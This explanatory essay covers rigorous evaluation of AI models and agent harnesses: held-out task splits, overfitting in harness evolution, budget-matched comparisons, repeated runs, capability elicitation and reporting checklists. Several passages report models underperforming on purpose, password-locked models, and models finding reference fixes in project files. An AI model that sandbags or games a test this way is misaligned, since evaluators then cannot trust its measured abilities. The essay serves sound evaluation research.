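*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside testers to divide their tasks into three groups. They use two to five tasks to see how the model behaves, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the score they publish. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, calls tuning and reporting on the same tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also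 asks testers to record every change, including settings they later dropped, along with the reason for it and its effect. Readers can then see how many set-ups the testers tried, which matters because the best of many scores is partly luck.

Scores often fall on new tasks. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI models can improve another agent's harness. In 115 of 162 runs, the final agent's test score was lower than the best score seen on the tasks used to choose among candidates. Some of the test tasks may have been harder, which would also lower scores.

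Holding out only a quarter of the tasks makes the final score imprecise. With 25 held-out tasks, a score of 58% has a standard error of about 10 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 77%. Narrowing that range to 5 points either way would take about 370 held-out tasks, and Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks.

### A harness that never called the model

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor and other Princeton researchers warned in *AI Agents That Matter* that many agent benchmarks had inadequate held-out sets or none at all, and that agents were taking shortcuts as a result. Programs now do much of the tuning. In "harness evolution", one model attempts the tasks, then the same model or another one reads the records of those attempts and edits the harness. The program repeats this many times and keeps the highest-scoring version.

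*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme result from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The model had only 0.8 billion weights and at first solved none of the tasks. After tuning, the harness had grown from 66 lines of code to 503, and the agent solved every task used for tuning. The new code never called the model. It contained a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found, along with fixed recipes, such as using the fridge to cool something.

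More tasks of the same kind might not expose such a harness. Ding and colleagues flag every case in which the tuned harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks, but they didn't flag this one. To catch the shortcut, a tester would need tasks that break the pattern, such as chores worded differently or objects in unusual places.

Their own method doesn't rely on held-out tasks. An AI agent, with a person checking its decisions at two points, finds the shortcuts in the tuned harness and switches them off. It also gives the original harness as much computation as the tuned one uses. The total gain then splits into three parts:

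$$\begin{aligned}
\text{overfitting} &= S(\text{tuned}) - S(\text{tuned, shortcuts off})\\
\text{extra computation} &= S(\text{original, same budget}) - S(\text{original})\\
\text{remainder} &= S(\text{tuned, shortcuts off}) - S(\text{original, same budget})
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose tuning raises a score from 40 to 70. If the tuned harness scores 55 without its shortcuts, 15 points of the gain came from overfitting. If the original harness scores 46 with the larger budget, another 6 came from extra computation. The other 9 points of the gain have neither cause.

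Ding and colleagues applied this method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and tuning program, and 21 showed a statistically significant gain. On average, overfitting explained 54% of the gain and extra computation 14%. Strong models overfitted too. When Claude Opus 4.8 tuned its own harness on a set of maths questions, its score rose by 48.6 points, all of it due to overfitting by the method's estimate.

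At most the remaining third of the gain could be general improvement, because the method removes only the shortcuts it detects. For two models working on software problems, it detected no overfitting and no benefit from extra computation, so it left the whole gain in the remainder. Yet both models did worse on held-out problems with the tuned harness than with the original. Testers therefore need to search for shortcuts and also test on held-out problems.

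Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, ran a held-out test on Terminal-Bench, with 45 tasks for tuning, 10 for choosing a version and 34 for the final score. The average score over three models was 63.2% both before and after tuning. With only 34 tasks, this result can't rule out a gain of a few points, but it makes a large one unlikely.

Some tuning does carry over. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports that a harness tuned on a different collection of tasks beat the original by 5.9 points on GAIA2, an agent benchmark. How well tuning carries over depends on the tuning method as well as the benchmark. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tuned agents on one set of tasks and then introduced a second set. GEPA, the automatic prompt optimiser, made strong gains on the first set, but its tuning helped only weakly or did harm on the second.

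### Matching budgets and removing parts

A tuned system often makes more attempts than the plain one, so a fair comparison gives the plain system the same number. Wang and colleagues did this on all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. They allowed five attempts or rounds of revision for every method except the single attempt, and averaged the scores over three models.

| Method | Score without access to the tests | Score when the tests could pick the best of five |
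| --- | --- | --- |
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Original harness, five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Original harness, revising the solution | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness tuned across all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness revised separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

The tuned harness raised the score from 67.6% to 79.0%, but most of that gain came from having several tries. Five ordinary attempts reach 82.0%. When the tests were available for tuning but only one attempt counted, the tuned harness scored 69.7%, about 2 points above the original.

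The same researchers found a much larger benefit on the ARC-AGI-3 public games. They started from VISTA with its memory-updating features switched off, then let the agent revise parts of its own harness as it played. The budget was 2,000 actions in every case.

| What the agent could revise | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only its solution | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its memory as well | 59.3 | 25.9 |
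| Its memory, skills and tools | 77.5 | 38.2 |

This is an ablation, a comparison that adds or removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. Memory raised Opus's score by 16 points but Terra's by only about 5, so testing a single model would have given a misleading idea of its value. The games suit this kind of tuning because they are unfamiliar and give constant feedback. But the agent fits its harness to each game separately, so the gain is evidence of adaptation during a task and doesn't show whether the finished harness would help with another game.

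Ablations can mislead when two parts do the same job. Suppose a plain system scores 40, a checklist alone raises it to 50, a reviewer alone also raises it to 50, and both together give 52. Removing either one from the full system lowers the score by only 2 points, so a tester who removes parts one at a time might conclude that neither matters. Testing every combination is worthwhile when there are only a few parts.

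An ablation also has to keep the model fixed. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how nine poor choices could together lower a score on SWE-bench Verified from 80.8% to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps are direct measurements on that benchmark, and each also switches to an older model. They interpolated the other six from related results and assumed all nine effects are independent. The example is a useful warning about careless tests, but it doesn't show how much a scaffold or a reasoning mode raises a score.

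### Repeating the runs

Repeated runs reduce the uncertainty in a score, but only up to a point. If the model solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$, and testers run each of $n$ tasks $R$ times, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{R}\right)$$

$\operatorname{Var}(p_i)$ reflects which tasks happened to be in the test, and more runs don't reduce it. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of succeeding on half of all tasks of some kind and a 30% chance on the other half. In a test with 25 of these tasks, the standard error is 9.8 points with one run per task and 6.9 points with five. It never falls below 6 points, regardless of the number of runs.

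Testers can compare two set-ups more precisely by running both on the same tasks and calculating the difference task by task. A hard task then lowers both scores, so it adds much less noise to the difference. Statistical models can also help. NIST, the US standards agency, fitted one to results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases using it gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques.

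Repeated runs also show whether tuning made a system more reliable or let it solve new tasks. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, ran each task up to 128 times. On a set of legal cases in which the model has to name the charges, a tuned harness raised the single-attempt score of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, by 25 points. With 64 attempts per case, the tuned harness solved 56 of 100 cases at least once, and the original solved 53. Tuning had mostly helped the model solve cases more often that it could already solve sometimes. The tuned small model beat the larger GPT-OSS-120B by 16 points with one attempt but trailed it by 4 with 64.

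In one search task, tuning extended what the system could do. One question required the name of the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the right page in 128 runs. The tuned harness searched for what it had just learned, found the page in 125 runs, and answered correctly in 122. A gain that doesn't extend what the system can do still helps a user who needs one reliable answer.

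### Deciding which failures to repair

Testers who want to measure a model's full ability have to decide which failures they may fix before the final scoring. METR's 2024 guidelines divide failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | What to do in the final test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off the instructions, or the model submits without checking although it has plenty of budget left | Repair it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
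| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it on practice tasks, then leave any that remain |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Either treat it as spurious, or fix it only on practice tasks |

A habit counts as spurious if it keeps recurring in the same direction and an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct it. GPT-5's habit in Codex of ending with an offer to do more, when no user was there to accept, seems to qualify. With a tradeoff, the fix is easy for one task but may cause trouble on others.

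The testers work through the failures on practice tasks until they have dealt with every major type, or until they have dealt with the five most important types and new ones keep appearing. They then run the held-out tasks and record why the agent fell short in each imperfect run, so that an outsider can check their decisions. A much higher score on the practice tasks than on the held-out tasks suggests overfitting. Finally, the testers state that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to improve it.

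Counting a repaired failure as a success makes sense when the worry is misuse, because an attacker could make the same repair, but it would mislead someone buying a product that still stops early. Developers may also prefer a low score if their models face restrictions above a certain threshold, so METR treats it as a sign of manipulation if excluding or rerunning attempts lowers the total. Successes need checking too, because models at high reasoning effort have found reference fixes in a project's files.

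METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", and had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it wrote them. The UK's AISI has since made similar practices standard for its own teams. Its researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, guard against leaks between tuning and test data, and share negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. They also consider whom the test is meant to represent, because a lone amateur and a well-funded group differ in skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can buy.

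### When a failed search limits what a model can do

If testers do all this and the model still fails at a dangerous task, they may want to conclude that nobody else could make it succeed. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines the assumptions behind that conclusion.

Testing can put an upper bound on what people could do by misusing a model only if the testers are at least as capable as the people they stand in for. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch all the lone terrorists who might try. The bound holds only while the model and the known methods stay the same, so a developer has to repeat the test as scaffolds improve. If the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model when scaffolds improve, and no team of testers can stand in for every machine learning researcher in the world.

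The model itself may also perform below its ability, for example because it avoids harmful tasks or imitates what a person would do. Developers can try to correct this by fine-tuning the model on similar tasks. Fine-tuning gives an upper bound on its ability only if the model also underperforms in training, the training penalises it for doing so, and the penalty changes its behaviour.

Any of these conditions can fail. If testers divide ten dangerous tasks equally between training and testing, and a model holds back on only one, that task may not be in the training half. Human graders can't penalise weak work if they don't recognise it as weak. Human demonstrations may teach a worse method. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did, so copying the experts might have made the agents less effective. Experiments with password-locked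 models can test whether training restores a hidden ability, but only up to a level that researchers have already seen.

How much a failed search proves depends on how good the search was. Let $q$ be the probability, before testing, that some realistic set-up would bring out the ability, and $d$ the probability that the testers would find such a set-up if it exists. After they find nothing, the probability that the ability is there is

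$$\frac{q(1-d)}{1-qd}$$

If $q = 50\%$, a failed search lowers the probability that the ability exists to only 41% if the search had a 30% chance of finding it, and to 9% if it had a 90% chance. Repeating the same set-up adds little to $d$. After a hundred independent failures, we can be 95% confident that this set-up succeeds less than about 3% of the time on that task, but we still don't know how well a different scaffold would do. METR acknowledges that another team might try 100 strategies and find a large improvement within a week, so it asks testers to declare only that they know of no easy improvement.

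Official requirements are much less specific than this. The International Network notes that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers who test a model to show that the result is sound under the test's own conditions, holds outside the test, and can be reproduced by others. In the US, the draft practices in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* are voluntary. A response from Princeton University researchers, *NIST benchmark reliability*, argues that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient" and that evaluators should also measure reliability. NIST has started testing models on data that their developers haven't seen, beginning with models that handle images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

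### What published studies leave out

The typical academic paper doesn't describe its set-up fully enough for readers to apply more than a few of these checks. *Frontier Lag*, an audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, measures both this problem and how far the tested models trail the best ones.

It rates models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models are meaningful. The median gap of 10.45 points is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The median covers the 12,668 of 18,574 papers whose models could be placed on the index.

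For papers that don't state a test date, the audit generally assumes testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap would be 14.84 points if the tests took place on the day of publication and 3.83 if they took place a year earlier. Among papers that state their test date, the gap is 3.52 points. That figure doesn't depend on an assumed date, but it may be too low for the literature as a whole, because researchers who report carefully may also choose better models. The typical paper was behind under every assumption, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

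The index doesn't measure how well the researchers used the model, so the audit separately checked which settings papers disclosed. Among the full texts to which each setting applied, 71.9% described the prompting strategy, 21.2% the reasoning mode and 5.6% the use of tools. Only 36 of 3,052 papers disclosed every setting that applied to them.

Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge several limits to their audit. They could read the full text of only about a quarter of the papers, and their search probably found about 60% of the relevant papers in two large topic areas. An AI model extracted the data, and two people checked a small sample of it. The audit records whether a paper mentions its prompts, but not how good they were. They also found no reliable sign that papers with negative conclusions had tested more outdated models, so the audit doesn't support dismissing negative findings in general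 as the product of old models.

The audit proposes a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. Its three core items are the exact model version, whether the paper makes claims about the frontier or only about a particular class of model, and whether reasoning was on. Reporting these would take about two sentences. Other items cover reasoning effort, tools, scaffolding, prompting, the number of runs and any comparison group. A separate specification sets a different minimum, the model version and test date, and the researchers haven't yet reconciled the two.

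None of the checklist's item titles mentions how many set-ups the researchers tried or which tasks they used for tuning, which is an important gap for a tuned result. The record that the International Network recommends would supply both. Without it, a paper could satisfy all 13 items while reporting only the prompt that happened to score best out of 50.

### Choosing which score to report

Comparing models also requires deciding whether to run each one in its developer's own harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey of agent systems, reports scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same software benchmark in different scaffolds, so comparing models in unrelated scaffolds is unreliable. *HarnessOpt-Bench* argues for a shared harness. In its tests, which asked models to improve another agent, the developers' own harnesses beat one shared harness in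 10 of 20 comparisons and another in only 6 of 20.

A shared harness can handicap some models more than others, as the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness did. If the models rank differently under another harness, a fair report gives both rankings. A different score may be relevant for other purposes.

| Question | Score to use | What to report with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could someone use this model to do harm? | The best score anyone has found, plus a margin for what the testers missed | The methods and effort, and which attackers the testers represent |
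| Did the tuning produce a general improvement? | The gain over the plain set-up on held-out tasks, at equal budget | The number of set-ups tried and an interval for the gain |
| Should a firm buy this product? | The product's score on the firm's own work, without repairs by the testers | The cost, the variation between runs and the staff time spent checking |
| Which of two models is better? | Scores in a shared set-up, or each model's best score after similar effort | The harnesses and budgets, and whether the order changes |
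| What can the public do with it? | The success rate of real users with ordinary access | Who the users were, which version they had and how much they had practised |
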